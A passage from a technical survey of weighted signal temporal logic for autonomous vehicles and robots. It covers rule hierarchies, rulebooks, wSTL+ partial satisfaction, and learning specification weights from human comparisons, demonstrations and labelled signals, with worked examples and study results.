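The designer now has to choose the band edges. Two nearly equal violations can still fall into different bands. Within a band, the lower-priority requirements determine which plan is better, so if one band covers speeding by 1 to 10 km/h, a small gain in comfort can justify going 9 km/h too fast instead of 2. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the banded problem may have a different best plan from the original one.

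A strict order also does not specify how to measure each violation. The first two paths in the table stray equally far from the lane, so the unweighted STL score gives them the same lane violation, although only one returns to the lane. Averaging over time would separate them, but Halder and colleagues object that averaging also mixes different requirements. In their example, one requirement violated by 100 and another met by 0.1 average to about −50, which hides how serious the violation is. They instead add the duration of a violation to its size for each predicate separately. A weight sets how much duration counts relative to distance, so weights remain even within a strict order.

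### Rule hierarchies for automated driving

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply strict priority only to whether a car satisfies each rule. With three rules, a path that satisfies all of them ranks first, one that satisfies only rules 1 and 2 ranks second, and one that satisfies only rules 1 and 3 ranks third. Satisfying rule 1 alone (fourth) still beats satisfying rules 2 and 3 (fifth). Working through N rules directly could take 2<sup>N</sup> optimizations in the worst case, so they put the ranking into a single reward:

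R = sum over the rules of ( a<sup>N−i+1</sup>·step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N )

Here ρᵢ is the score of rule i, step(ρᵢ) is 1 if ρᵢ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and a is a constant greater than 2. The scores must lie between −a/2 and a/2. With three rules and a = 2.01, satisfying rule 1 adds 8.12, while satisfying rules 2 and 3 adds 4.04 + 2.01 = 6.05. The last term can differ by at most 2.01 between two paths, which is less than the gap of 2.07. Weights this small are enough because the step function counts each rule only as satisfied or violated.

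The reward strictly ranks paths by which rules they break, but not by how badly they break them. Suppose two paths both violate rule 1 and satisfy rule 2, with scores of (−0.9, 0.9) and (−0.1, 0.05). If the average score breaks the tie, the first path wins with 0 against −0.025, even though it violates the more important rule by nine times as much. Veer and colleagues let the designer choose the tie-breaker.

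The version for gradient methods replaces the step with a smooth S-shaped curve, so close to the boundary a lower-priority rule can again outweigh a higher-priority one. In a two-rule hierarchy with the paper's settings, a path that meets rule 1 by 0.01 and violates rule 2 by 1 gets a reward of about 1.8, while a path that violates rule 1 by 0.01 and meets rule 2 by 1 gets about 4.2. The theorem covers the step version but not the smooth one.

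The planner first evaluates 7,776 candidate paths, which takes less than 0.04 seconds on a graphics processor, and then refines the best one by gradient steps. In simulated road and intersection scenarios, it produced 7 to 10 plans per second without retuning between scenarios.

A designer may not want to rank every pair of requirements. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rule is any function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, and a rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order of priority, which can leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule. If the rulebook ranks every pair of rules, this becomes the lexicographic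 order.

One rulebook example resembles the blocked road. A car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or swing out of the lane on a shorter or a longer path. Not being blocked has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and distance from the obstacle fall in between, with neither ranked above the other. Under this rulebook, stopping is worst and the shorter swing is better than the longer one, but squeezing past and swinging out are not ranked against each other. Squeezing past becomes the best option if lane keeping is placed above distance, and the shorter swing becomes the best if distance is placed above lane keeping.

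A weighted score cannot leave a question open in this way, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered. Censi and colleagues value the freedom this gives to whoever implements the rulebook, although developers must still settle the open questions before a planner can use it. They also prove that three changes preserve every strict preference the rulebook already expresses:

- adding a priority between two rules
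- adding a new rule below all the others
- merging two rules of equal rank, for example into a weighted sum

Under the normalized rule, each new requirement changes the trade-off between the existing ones. This would make it hard for a national authority to publish a list of weights and let regions add to it, but the authority could do this with a common rulebook.

The third change shows that strict priority between levels can be combined with weights within a level. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also groups rules into classes of equal priority and ranks the classes, but it compares rules within a class by the largest violation. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) computes control inputs from ranked classes like these by relaxing rules in repeated rounds.

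Weights are better than a strict order for requirements that a designer is willing to trade against each other, such as comfort and travel time. A strict order that put travel time first would allow any amount of discomfort to save a second. Weights also give a solver a single objective. However, Halder and colleagues criticize them for depending heavily on the scenario and being easy to misread. The blocked road example shows this dependence, since weights that work for a two-step detour fail for a four-step one.

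### All or nothing: wSTL+

The hierarchies above rank whole requirements, while wSTL+ lets the designer decide for each operator whether partial satisfaction is acceptable. Cardona and Vasile introduced wSTL+ in 2023 in *Preferences on Partial Satisfaction using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. It keeps the ordinary operators, now called inclusive, and adds exclusive versions, which Cardona Calderon defines as follows.

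| Exclusive operator | True when |
|---|---|
| "and" | all parts hold, or none does |
| "or" | exactly one part holds |
| "always" | φ holds at every step of the interval, or at none |
| "eventually" | φ holds at exactly one step of the interval |
| "until" | φ₂ holds at exactly one step of the interval, and φ₁ holds up to then |

An exclusive "and" is satisfied when both requirements are met or when neither is, so it is not stricter than an ordinary "and". One of Cardona Calderon's case studies used it to specify that a robot be in two regions at the same time. The robot went to the overlap when the regions overlapped and visited neither when they did not, which also satisfied the formula.

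The printed score for the exclusive "or" is the smaller of the largest rᵢ and the largest −rᵢ, where rᵢ is the score of part i. It is positive whenever at least one part holds and at least one fails, which for two parts means that exactly one holds. But for three parts with scores of 1, 1 and −1, it is 1 even though two parts hold. Taking the smaller of the largest score and the negative of the second largest would fix this. The exclusive "eventually" has the same flaw over three or more steps. The optimization avoids the flaw by limiting the number of parts that hold.

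That optimization has two stages. The first is a MILP that gives each part of the formula a satisfaction fraction between 0 and 1. A predicate gets 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. An inclusive "and" or "always" gets the weighted mean of its parts' fractions, and an inclusive "or" or "eventually" gets the largest of its parts' weighted fractions, where the largest weight is 1. An exclusive "and" or "always" uses the same mean, but its fraction must be 0 or 1. The second stage maximizes the smallest margin among the predicates that hold in the first stage's solution.

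The size of a violation no longer matters in the first stage. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two single-step requirements, satisfying only the important one gives a fraction of 0.8, and satisfying only the minor one gives 0.2. But the trade-off returns when a requirement covers many steps. If the important one is an "always" over ten steps, breaking it at one step lowers the total by only 0.08, and the controller will do so if that lets it gain 0.2 from the minor requirement. An exclusive "always" prevents this, because one broken step would drop that requirement's own fraction from 1 to 0 and lower the total by the full 0.8. Neither stage limits how far the robot strays from a requirement it has already broken, so leaving the lane by 10 centimetres counts the same as leaving it by 3 metres.

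Cardona Calderon compares three objectives for the first stage. One maximizes the fraction of the whole formula that is satisfied. The other two give priority to parts near the top of the formula. Of these, one optimizes each level in turn, and the other divides each successive level's contribution by a further factor of P, a constant larger than the horizon times the length of the formula. As derived above, this constant works because the score counts satisfied parts, so it has a smallest step and an upper limit. Cardona Calderon warns that a badly chosen P causes numerical problems.

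The choice of objective can determine whether the robot meets any of the conflicting requirements. In one test without weights, a robot had to stay in region B, at the lower right, and in region D, at the upper left, during the same steps. Both objectives based on levels sent it to D. The whole-formula objective sent it to the lower left, where it was in neither region. Each region is defined by four inequalities, two per coordinate. In D the robot meets all four for D and two for B, and at the lower left it meets three for each, so the total is six in both places. Cardona Calderon built this example to be symmetrical and notes that different time intervals would break the tie.

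Weights can also break ties between requirements that cannot all be met. In one such conflict, the method without weights sent the robot to B only because the formula listed B first. With weights of 0.5 for B and 1 for D, the robot went to D. In random tests with up to 200 parts, the weighted program was slower than an ordinary STL program but faster than the unweighted program for partial satisfaction. Cardona Calderon suggests that weights help the solver run faster by breaking ties.

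An engineer also learns more about a failed plan from the fractions than from a single score. In a farming task for a team of robots with different sensors, the ordinary program returned a score of −6 for one mission. The three partial-satisfaction objectives found plans that fulfilled between 92.9% and 97.2% of it.

However, the weights on alternatives can give a plan that violates the formula a higher whole-formula objective than one that satisfies it. Suppose a robot must keep its distance from people for ten steps and visit A or B, with priorities of 1 for A and 0.1 for B. Keeping its distance and visiting B satisfies the whole formula but gives a fraction of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. Coming too close at two steps to visit A gives (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9, so the program selects the violating plan. A sound weighted score prevents this, because it would be above 0 for the first plan and below 0 for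 the second.

The safeguard is to run the ordinary weighted program first and turn to partial satisfaction only if that program has no solution. In Halder and colleagues' system, a standard planner looks for a path that meets every requirement, and the minimum-violation planner starts only if the standard planner finds none. They also recommend that an operator or an automated check approve the resulting path, and that the car carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision if the path is not approved.

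## Learning weights from comparisons and rankings

A passenger can say which of two car rides was better, but not that the distance to a pedestrian three seconds before the crossing should have weight 0.4. Researchers therefore collect judgements about whole signals and search for weights that reproduce those judgements.

Karagulle and colleagues set up this problem for self-driving cars. An engineer writes the traffic rules as an STL formula and leaves the weights unknown. A person watches pairs of drives and picks one from each pair. The task is to find a weight valuation, meaning one number for every weight in the formula, such that for every pair

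r(preferred drive) > r(other drive)

where r is the score under the product rule.

Often no valuation satisfies all these inequalities, because people contradict themselves or because the formula cannot express their preferences. The method therefore maximizes the number of correctly ordered pairs, which satisfies every inequality when that is possible.

Soundness limits which preferences can be learned. Some drivers prefer illegally rolling past a stop sign to stopping fully. A drive that breaks the rules has a negative score under every valuation, so no weights can rank it above a lawful drive. The learner cannot fit that comparison, so it fits the others. This protection covers only the rules in the formula, so a drive that is dangerous in a way the engineer did not write down can still rank highest.

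### Why the weights fit in a box

Weights can be any positive numbers, so the search space is unbounded. Karagulle and colleagues prove that searching between 0 and 1 is enough to find every ordering of signals that any positive weights can produce. The proof uses the two rescalings described earlier, which leave the order of signals unchanged. One multiplies all the outermost weights by the same factor, and the other moves a common factor from an inner operator's weights to the weight above it.

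The earlier four-step example had weights of (1.5, 0.3, 3, 1.2) on "eventually" and (1, 2) on the "and" inside it. The rescaling starts at the bottom:

1. Divide the "and" weights by their largest value, 2, which gives (0.5, 1).
2. Multiply the "eventually" weights by 2 to compensate, which gives (3, 0.6, 6, 2.4). Every signal still has its original score.
3. Divide the "eventually" weights by their largest value, 6, which gives (0.5, 0.1, 1, 0.4).

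The example signal's score falls from 6 to 1, and every other signal's score falls by the same factor.

The box contains a valuation for every achievable ranking, but random points in it do not cover the rankings evenly. If the two weights of an "and" are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first is more than ten times the second in only one draw out of 20. Matching a person with several strong preferences may require a combination of weights that random draws rarely produce.

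### Random sampling and gradient descent

The simpler method draws valuations at random from the box, counts how many pairs each one orders correctly and keeps the best. Karagulle and colleagues also require the two scores in a pair to differ by more than 5% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores of all signals. A controller that uses the weights should then reflect the preferences more reliably.

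Gradient descent cannot work on the count directly, because a small change in the weights usually changes the order of no pair. The researchers replace the count with a smooth loss. Each pair contributes

1 / (1 + exp(M·(r⁺ − r⁻ − ε)))

where r⁺ is the preferred signal's score, r⁻ is the other's, M is a large number and ε is a small shift, set to 0.01. The contribution is near 0 if the preferred signal leads by clearly more than ε, and near 1 if it trails. A second term keeps the weights from growing far beyond their starting size. Smooth versions of the minimum and maximum make the score differentiable.

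A large M brings back the flatness that the loss is meant to remove. With M = 100, a pair misordered by 0.2 has a slope below one ten-millionth, so it hardly affects the search. A smaller M gives a usable slope but makes the loss a worse approximation of the count. Softer minima and maxima also help the search converge, but may weaken soundness. The researchers ran the method from eleven starting points, ten random and one with the weights of plain STL.

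### The driving study

Eight people aged 25 to 35, six men and two women, judged simulated drives in two scenarios. In one, a car approaching a stop sign must come to a full stop. In the other, the car must keep below a speed limit and stay short of a crosswalk until a pedestrian has left it. For each scenario, Karagulle and colleagues simulated 100 lawful drives and formed 50 pairs, leaving out pairs whose drives were too alike to tell apart. They asked the stop-sign questions twice to measure each person's consistency.

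The experiments compared these methods with two standard ways of learning from comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, each signal has a value, and the probability of choosing one signal over another rises with the difference between their values. A support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary between pairs in which the first signal is better and pairs in which the second is better. Both baselines used a signal's strength in five frequency bands and its unweighted STL score as features.

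For each participant, the researchers randomly split the 50 pairs into 35 for training and 15 for testing, and repeated this ten times. Random sampling used 1,000 valuations per split. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wSTL, random sampling | 81.2 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
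| wSTL, gradient descent | 80.2 | 72.4 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry | 82.7 | 75.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| SVM | 78.9 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

Random sampling and the SVM predicted unseen pairs about equally well in the stop sign scenario, and sampling did 2.7 points better in the pedestrian scenario. With eight participants and 50 pairs each, the safest conclusion is that the weighted formula predicts preferences about as well as the baselines. Gradient descent was much slower in the stop sign scenario and too slow to finish on the more complex pedestrian formula. All the methods did worse on unseen pairs for less consistent participants.

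The larger difference is in safety. For one participant, the researchers simulated 100 unlawful drives at the stop sign, paired each with a lawful one and checked which drive each learned model ranked higher. After training on lawful drives only, the Bradley–Terry model ranked the unlawful drive higher in 60% of the test pairs and the SVM in 69%, while the weighted formula never did.

Adding 50 pairs of lawful and unlawful drives to the training data cut these errors on the 50 remaining pairs to 13% for the Bradley–Terry model and 0% for the SVM. So a baseline can learn to avoid violations if its training data contains enough of them, but it is not guaranteed to do so on new pairs. Realistic examples of violations can also be hard to obtain.

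The weighted formula's perfect result follows from soundness, and plain STL would achieve it too, as the training figures show. The learned weights ordered 46 of the 50 lawful pairs (92%) correctly. Any weights order the 50 mixed pairs correctly, so the combined accuracy is 96 out of 100, as reported.

### Choosing the questions

Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 comparisons could overwhelm a participant. In a follow-up from 2024, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, choose each question in the light of the previous answers. They assume that each person has an unknown valuation, and they estimate it as follows:

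1. Draw a fixed set of valuations from the box and give each the same probability.
2. For each remaining pair of signals, compute how much the answer should narrow down the valuations on average, and ask about the pair with the highest value.
3. Raise the probability of each valuation that predicted the person's answer, and lower the others, using Bayes' rule.
4. Stop when one valuation has a probability of 99% or the question limit is reached, and return the most probable valuation.

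Suppose four equally probable valuations remain and the person answers reliably. If two valuations predict that the person will pick the first drive and two predict the second, the answer always leaves two. If three predict the first and one predicts the second, the answer usually leaves three, so the evenly split question is better.

People do not answer reliably, so step 3 needs a model of mistakes. The method uses the Bradley–Terry model with the weighted score as the value:

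P(choose drive 1 over drive 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The size of the weights matters here, although it does not affect the order. Doubling the outermost weights doubles r₁ − r₂, so the model treats the same person as more decisive. The researchers scale these weights up until every valuation gives its favoured answer a probability of at least 1 − u, for a chosen u. In the study with people, u was 0.36, which requires the scores in every pair to differ by at least 0.58.

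With a very small u, the method treats answers as nearly certain, so a single answer that conflicts with a valuation practically eliminates it. In simulations, a very small u fitted the answers already given but predicted the remaining pairs poorly. With u between 0.32 and 0.46, the method found the right valuation in fewer than 12 questions.

A theorem limits how much this tolerance can cost. Among the questions asked, the most probable valuation agrees with the valuation that matches the most answers on at least a fraction

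1 − ln(1 − u) / ln(u)

of them. At u = 0.36 this is 56%, so over 12 questions the two could still disagree on five. The proof also assumes that some valuation in the sample matches every answer. Otherwise the bound can fail. Suppose the best valuation matches 11 of 12 answers but gave the twelfth a probability of one in a billion. A valuation that matches only the twelfth answer, and gave the other 11 a probability of 0.36 each, can end up more probable, although the two valuations disagree on all 12 questions.

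### Tests of the online method

In simulations with a known valuation and error-free answers, the method needed a median of 10 questions in each of two scenarios, compared with 25.5 and 24 when questions were chosen at random. When the true valuation was not in the sample, the estimate matched it on 88% of all pairs for a pedestrian crossing and 83% for an overtaking manoeuvre.

The researchers then tested the method with 11 people in a driving simulator. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 lawful drives per scenario, with cues such as "aggressive" or "cautious". Each participant answered up to 12 questions per scenario and then three validation questions, which compared the drive with the highest learned score to those with the lowest and median scores and to a random drive. The researchers discarded one participant's overtaking data, leaving 21 cases.

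The learned weights matched 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the validation answers, where guessing would give 50%. In the 17 cases that reached the 99% threshold, they matched 86% of the validation answers. With three validation questions per case, these percentages correspond to about 50 of 63 answers overall and 44 of 51 in the cases that reached the threshold. The other four cases therefore had about 6 matches out of 12, no better than guessing. This makes a low probability a useful warning that more answers or a different formula may be needed. The study did not compare the learned weights with the unweighted score or with another learning method.

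Drives 0 and 2 have similar distances to the pedestrian over time, but one participant's weights ranked drive 0 second and drive 2 eleventh out of 17, while another's ranked drive 2 fifth and drive 0 thirteenth. In the six question logs the researchers kept, nobody compared these two drives directly. Karagulle and colleagues take the rankings as a sign that the logic captures more complex features than a simple distance between signals, but the rankings could equally reflect weights that the 12 answers only loosely determined.

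The researchers also added some requirements to the formulas only for their weights, so that the formulas could capture more preferences. The pedestrian formula, for example, limits acceleration to 10 and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 30. Every sensible drive meets both limits, but such a requirement can still decide the ranking if its weight is small enough.

Karagulle and colleagues note in this paper that a larger weight can give a part of the formula more or less influence, depending on the formula. They conclude that "the magnitude of weights is not easy to interpret", but that the order of the scores is easy to interpret. This is more cautious than the later claim that each learned weight measures relative importance.

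### Driving with the learned weights

4C, another 2024 method listed on this research project's web page, *Safe Preference Learning*, turns the learned preferences into a driving controller. The controller maximizes λr − J subject to r > 0, where r uses the learned weights and J measures how far the planned drive departs from one the user recorded. When a recorded drive came too close to the pedestrian, the planned drive still kept the required distance.

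Without the recorded drive, the simulated car did not drive naturally. It raised its score by slowing down or steering towards the edge of the lane, because the formula rewards distance from the pedestrian and does not describe normal steering. The comparisons could not correct this, since they only adjust weights on requirements already in the formula.

Four people tried the system. Three preferred the plan that followed the learned preferences more strongly over one that stayed closer to their recorded drive. Three also preferred their recorded drive to the plan because the drive was smoother. The planner's simplified car model may have caused some of the jerkiness, so the test provides little evidence about whether the weights were right.

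### An exact method

Random sampling and gradient descent can both miss the best valuation. A MILP solver can find it and prove it is optimal, but the controller encoding becomes nonlinear when the weights are unknown, because they multiply one another. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) solve this in two steps, structural pruning and the log-transform.

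**Structural pruning** uses the sign of each part's unweighted score. If a signal satisfies the whole formula, the method removes every part that scores 0 or less. This is safe because a satisfied "and" has no such parts, and a satisfied "or" always has a positive part that scores higher. If the signal violates the formula, the method removes every part that scores 0 or more. Positive weights do not change signs, so the method removes the same parts under every valuation and needs only one pass before the search.

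**The log-transform** replaces each weight w with a new variable v = ln w, which turns every product into a sum because ln(w₁w₂) = ln w₁ + ln w₂. Logarithms preserve order, so the largest and smallest terms stay the same. They exist only for positive numbers, so pruning has to come first.

Take a robot that must reach charging station A or B and keep its distance from people. Let a, b and c be its scores for reaching A, reaching B and keeping its distance. With weights w₁ and w₂ on the two parts of the "and", and w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub> on the stations,

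r = min( w₁·max(w<sub>A</sub>·a, w<sub>B</sub>·b), w₂·c )

A user prefers run X to run Y:

| Run | a | b | c | Unweighted score | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | min(2·w₁w<sub>A</sub>, w₂) |
| Y | −1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | min(4·w₁w<sub>B</sub>, 2·w₂) |

The unweighted score ranks the runs the wrong way round. Taking logarithms gives

ln r(X) = min(v₁ + v<sub>A</sub> + 0.69, v₂)

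ln r(Y) = min(v₁ + v<sub>B</sub> + 1.39, v₂ + 0.69)

X scores higher if both terms in its minimum exceed at least one term in Y's. They cannot both exceed v₂ + 0.69, because one of them is v₂. So both must exceed v₁ + v<sub>B</sub> + 1.39, which gives two linear conditions:

v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub> > 0.69  and  v₂ − v₁ − v<sub>B</sub> > 1.39

In terms of the weights, w<sub>A</sub> must be more than twice w<sub>B</sub>, and w₂ more than four times w₁w<sub>B</sub>. Setting w<sub>B</sub> = 0.2 and the other weights to 1 meets both conditions and gives scores of 1 for X and 0.8 for Y. In larger problems, the solver uses binary variables to choose which term of each minimum or maximum to use. Another binary variable for each pair is 1 if the pair is in the right order, and the solver maximizes the sum of these pair variables.

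If both runs violate the formula, the method takes logarithms of the sizes of the violations, swaps minima and maxima, and requires the preferred run to have the smaller violation. For example, one run might reach A but come 0.5 metres too close to someone, while another keeps its distance but misses A by 1 metre and B by 2. The sizes of their violations are 0.5·w₂ and w₁·min(w<sub>A</sub>, 2w<sub>B</sub>). With the weights above, these are 0.5 and 0.4, so the run that misses both stations ranks higher. If one run satisfies the formula and the other does not, the weights cannot affect their order.

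In practice, the box's lower bound on each weight has to be raised above 0, because a solver works with a finite range for each variable and the logarithm of a weight falls without limit as the weight approaches 0. This limits how unequal the weights can be.

A ranking of n signals becomes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which the same program handles. The program can prove that a valuation orders as many pairs correctly as any weights can, but for some rankings no valuation orders every pair correctly.

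### Five comparisons for a robot

Karagulle and colleagues first tested the exact method on a map with the same regions as the A-or-B navigation task. They drew ten random valuations, computed a path for each and grouped the paths into five pairs. Then they learned weights from three sets of answers: an original set, that set with one answer reversed, and that set with all five reversed. A controller that maximized the learned score produced a different path for each set.

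They conclude that the method responds to small changes in preferences. But the formula has at least 64 weights on time steps alone, so many valuations will usually fit five comparisons, and valuations that fit equally well could lead to different paths. To tell whether a path changed because of the answers or because of which valuation was chosen, one would have to solve each set of answers several times from different starting points and compare the paths. The test also did not measure whether the person who gave the answers would prefer each new path.

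### Formula 1 rankings

In the larger test, Karagulle and colleagues used Italian Grand Prix races at Monza to learn what distinguishes a good race from a poor one. They trained on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and tested on the 2025 race, leaving out 2023 because a false start shortened that race. The formula is the conjunction of five requirements described earlier. They corrected lap times for pit stops and fuel weight, and ignored lap times and gaps while a safety car or yellow flag slowed the field.

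The solver started from the best of 10,000 random valuations and ran for up to four hours. For comparison, the researchers repeated random sampling 1,000 times, with 10,000 valuations each time. The table gives the percentage of pairs of cars in the right order, and for sampling it gives the mean and standard deviation of that percentage.

| Formula and method | Finishers only, training | Finishers only, test | All cars, training | All cars, test |
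|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five requirements, sampling | 86.7 ± 0.6 | 82.5 ± 2.6 | 81.2 ± 0.8 | 78.8 ± 10.4 |
| All five requirements, exact method | 92.9 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Without lap times, sampling | 86.7 ± 0.7 | 82.5 ± 2.5 | 81.3 ± 0.8 | 78.9 ± 10.0 |
| Without lap times, exact method | 93.9 | 81.7 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

For cars that finished, the exact method fits the training races 6 points better than sampling does, but it is no better on the 2025 test race. With retired cars and non-starters included, the exact method scores 85.3% in both training and testing. Sampling scores 78.8% on the test race, and the difference is within one standard deviation. Without the lap-time requirement, the exact method's score falls from 90.2% in training to 64.7% in testing. Karagulle and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting and suggest a stronger penalty on large weights or a more representative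 formula.

The formula without lap times reached higher training accuracy, which suggests that the solver ran out of time before finding the best weights for the full formula. If the weight on lap times is large enough relative to the others, that requirement doesn't affect the minimum for any car that meets it. The full formula should therefore be able to fit the training races about as well as the shorter one, but its training accuracy is 1 point lower for finishers and 5 points lower for all cars. The researchers acknowledge that a time limit removes the guarantee of an optimum. The weaker fit may even have helped the full formula on the 2025 race, where it did better than the shorter one.

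Removing lap times also changed the sampling results by at most 0.1 points. This is hard to reconcile with the reported importance of the learned weights, in which lap times rank second for finishers and first for all cars. With a limit of 150 seconds per lap, a lap-time margin is probably too large to set the minimum under most random weights.

The starting-position requirement, 20th place or better, causes a different problem. A car that starts 20th meets it with a margin of exactly 0, so the car's total score cannot exceed 0, whatever the weights. The model must therefore rank that car behind every car that meets all five requirements with a positive margin, whatever happens in the race.

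The researchers rescaled every signal and threshold to the range from 0 to 1, separately for each year, so that channels with large numbers would not dominate. Since units act as weights, this choice affects the result. If the longest pit stop in one year takes 40 seconds, a 24-second stop, which is 6 seconds inside the limit of 30, has a margin of 6/40 = 0.15. If one car spends 120 seconds in the pits the next year, a 24-second stop by any other car has a margin of 0.05, so it counts for a third as much under the same learned weight.

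Karagulle and colleagues also predicted the 2025 result from only the laps driven so far. Accuracy for finishers passed 85% after 15 laps, higher than the 81.7% for the whole race. They do not explain the difference. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as an analysis of Formula 1. The results do not show how much the weights contribute, because the comparison leaves out the unweighted formula and a simple ranking by starting position.

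## Learning weights from demonstrations and labelled signals

Besides comparing signals that someone else produced, people can show what they want by recording a demonstration, in which they do the task themselves, for example by driving a car while a computer records the signals. They can also label existing signals as good or bad. Demonstrations are harder to learn from than labelled signals because they usually contain only good behaviour.

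### Why good examples alone teach nothing

Along with their exact method for comparisons, Karagulle and colleagues propose an objective for demonstrations, although they test the method only on comparisons and rankings. The learner chooses the weights that maximize the sum of the demonstrations' scores,

r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s<sub>D</sub>)

where r is the score under the product rule and every weight lies between a lower and an upper bound.

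Suppose every demonstration satisfies the formula, as lawful drives do. Raising a weight then never lowers the sum:

1. Structural pruning leaves only the parts with positive scores.
2. A larger weight on a part with a positive score gives a larger product.
3. A minimum or maximum never falls when one of its inputs rises.
4. So each demonstration's score rises or stays the same, and so does the sum.

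Setting every weight to its upper bound is therefore always optimal, so a cautious driver and an aggressive one get the same weights as long as both obey the rules. If the bound is 1, these weights give the unweighted STL score. If the bound is 10, a predicate below one weighted operator has a base weight of 10 and a predicate below two has 100, so the weights reflect how the engineer nested the formula.

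The upper bound is often not the only optimal choice. Suppose the corridor between a person and a shelf now has 0.8 metres of spare room, and a demonstrator steers the robot through with a margin of 0.6 metres to the person and 0.2 to the shelf. The score is the smaller of 0.6w₁ and 0.2w₂. With weights of at most 1, the highest possible score is 0.2, reached when w₂ = 1 and w₁ is anywhere from 1/3 to 1. The value of w₁ that a solver returns from this range does not depend on the demonstrator's priorities.

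A demonstration that violates the formula also affects the weights. Suppose one demonstration has margins of 0.5 and 0.2, and another has −0.4 and 0.3. The sum is highest at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 1, so the learner lowers the weight on the requirement that the second demonstration broke. If the second demonstration's violation were 0.6, w₁ would fall to its lower bound.

### What a penalty on large weights changes

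Karagulle and colleagues allow an extra term for the size of the weights, which they print as f + λ|w|<sub>p</sub>, where f is the objective and |w|<sub>p</sub> is a norm measuring the overall size of the weights. Since the learner maximizes f, a positive λ rewards large weights and makes the upper bound the only optimal choice. They probably intend a penalty, f − λ|w|<sub>p</sub>, because they suggest increasing λ to reduce overfitting.

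With a penalty of λ(w₁ + w₂), a score of r in the corridor requires weights of at least r/0.6 for the person and r/0.2 for the shelf. These add up to about 6.67r, so the learner maximizes r(1 − 6.67λ). If λ is below 0.15, the best score is still 0.2, and the learner picks the smallest weights that reach it, 1/3 for the person and 1 for the shelf. Above 0.15, both weights fall to their lower bound. A second copy of the same demonstration doubles this threshold to 0.3, so the right λ depends on the number of demonstrations.

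The penalty also complicates the exact method, because the solver works with the logarithms of weights and scores, and a sum of scores is not linear in those logarithms. Summing the logarithms of the scores would be linear, but it maximizes the product of the scores instead of their sum. The two objectives can give different weights. At λ = 0.2, the penalized score puts both weights at their lower bound, while the penalized logarithm still gives 1/3 and 1.

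### The same demonstration under three rules

Another remedy is to make the weights add up to 1, so that raising one weight lowers the other. The result then depends on the scoring rule. In the table, p is the weight for the person and 1 − p is the weight for the shelf.

| Rule | Score of the demonstration | Best weight for the person | Best weight for the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | smaller of 0.6p and 0.2(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
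| Normalized | smaller of 0.6(1 − p) and 0.2p | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Averaged | 0.6<sup>p</sup> · 0.2<sup>1−p</sup> | as close to 1 as allowed | as close to 0 as allowed |

The first two rows describe the same behaviour. A controller that uses either pair of weights with its corresponding rule divides the 0.8 metres exactly as the person did, into 0.6 and 0.2. Without the rules, a reader would draw opposite conclusions from the two pairs about whether the person or the shelf matters more.

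The averaged rule gives a worse result. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would reproduce the demonstration, because this rule makes each margin proportional to its weight. But maximizing the objective puts nearly all the weight on the larger margin, since that gives the highest average. A controller using those weights would steer the robot almost to the shelf's safety limit.

The objective selects the weights that give the demonstration the highest score. But the designer needs weights that rank the demonstration above the other plans the person could have chosen, so the learner must also be given some of those plans.

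Suppose the learner also knows that the demonstrator could have taken the middle path, with margins of 0.4 and 0.4, or moved closer to the shelf, with margins of 0.7 and 0.1. Under the product rule, the demonstration beats the middle path only if the shelf's weight is more than twice the person's, and beats the other plan only if the shelf's weight is less than six times the person's. Alternatives closer to the demonstration narrow this range towards a ratio of 3. Under the normalized rule, the same plans give the person two to six times the shelf's weight. Under the averaged rule, they put the person's weight between about 0.63 and 0.82, which includes the correct 0.75.

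An engineer can take the alternatives from rejected drives, lower-ranked signals or randomly generated plans, pair each one with the demonstration and use the methods for comparisons. An alternative is informative only if it involves a trade-off. For example, a plan with margins of 0.1 and 0.1 scores below the demonstration under any weights, so it doesn't help determine them. Random plans are also risky because the person may never have considered them and might have liked some just as much.

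### Training a network on labelled signals

Labels provide a comparison class directly. In the network by Yan and Julius, whose neurons compute a weighted average that leans towards the worst part, the user fixes the structure of the formula and supplies signals labelled 1 or −1. To make the formula accept the first group and reject the second, training minimizes the sum, over all signals, of

exp(−ζ·l·r)

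where l is the signal's label, r is its weighted score and ζ is a positive constant. With ζ = 1, a signal with a score of 2 adds 0.14 to the loss if its label is 1, and 7.39 if its label is −1.

Yan and Julius tested whether the network could detect when an office was occupied. The data were temperature, relative humidity, light, carbon dioxide and humidity ratio, recorded by a sensor every minute in February 2015. They cut the data into 16-minute windows in which the room was either occupied or empty throughout, giving 744 for training and 186 for testing. The formula was a single "always" operator over the 16 minutes.

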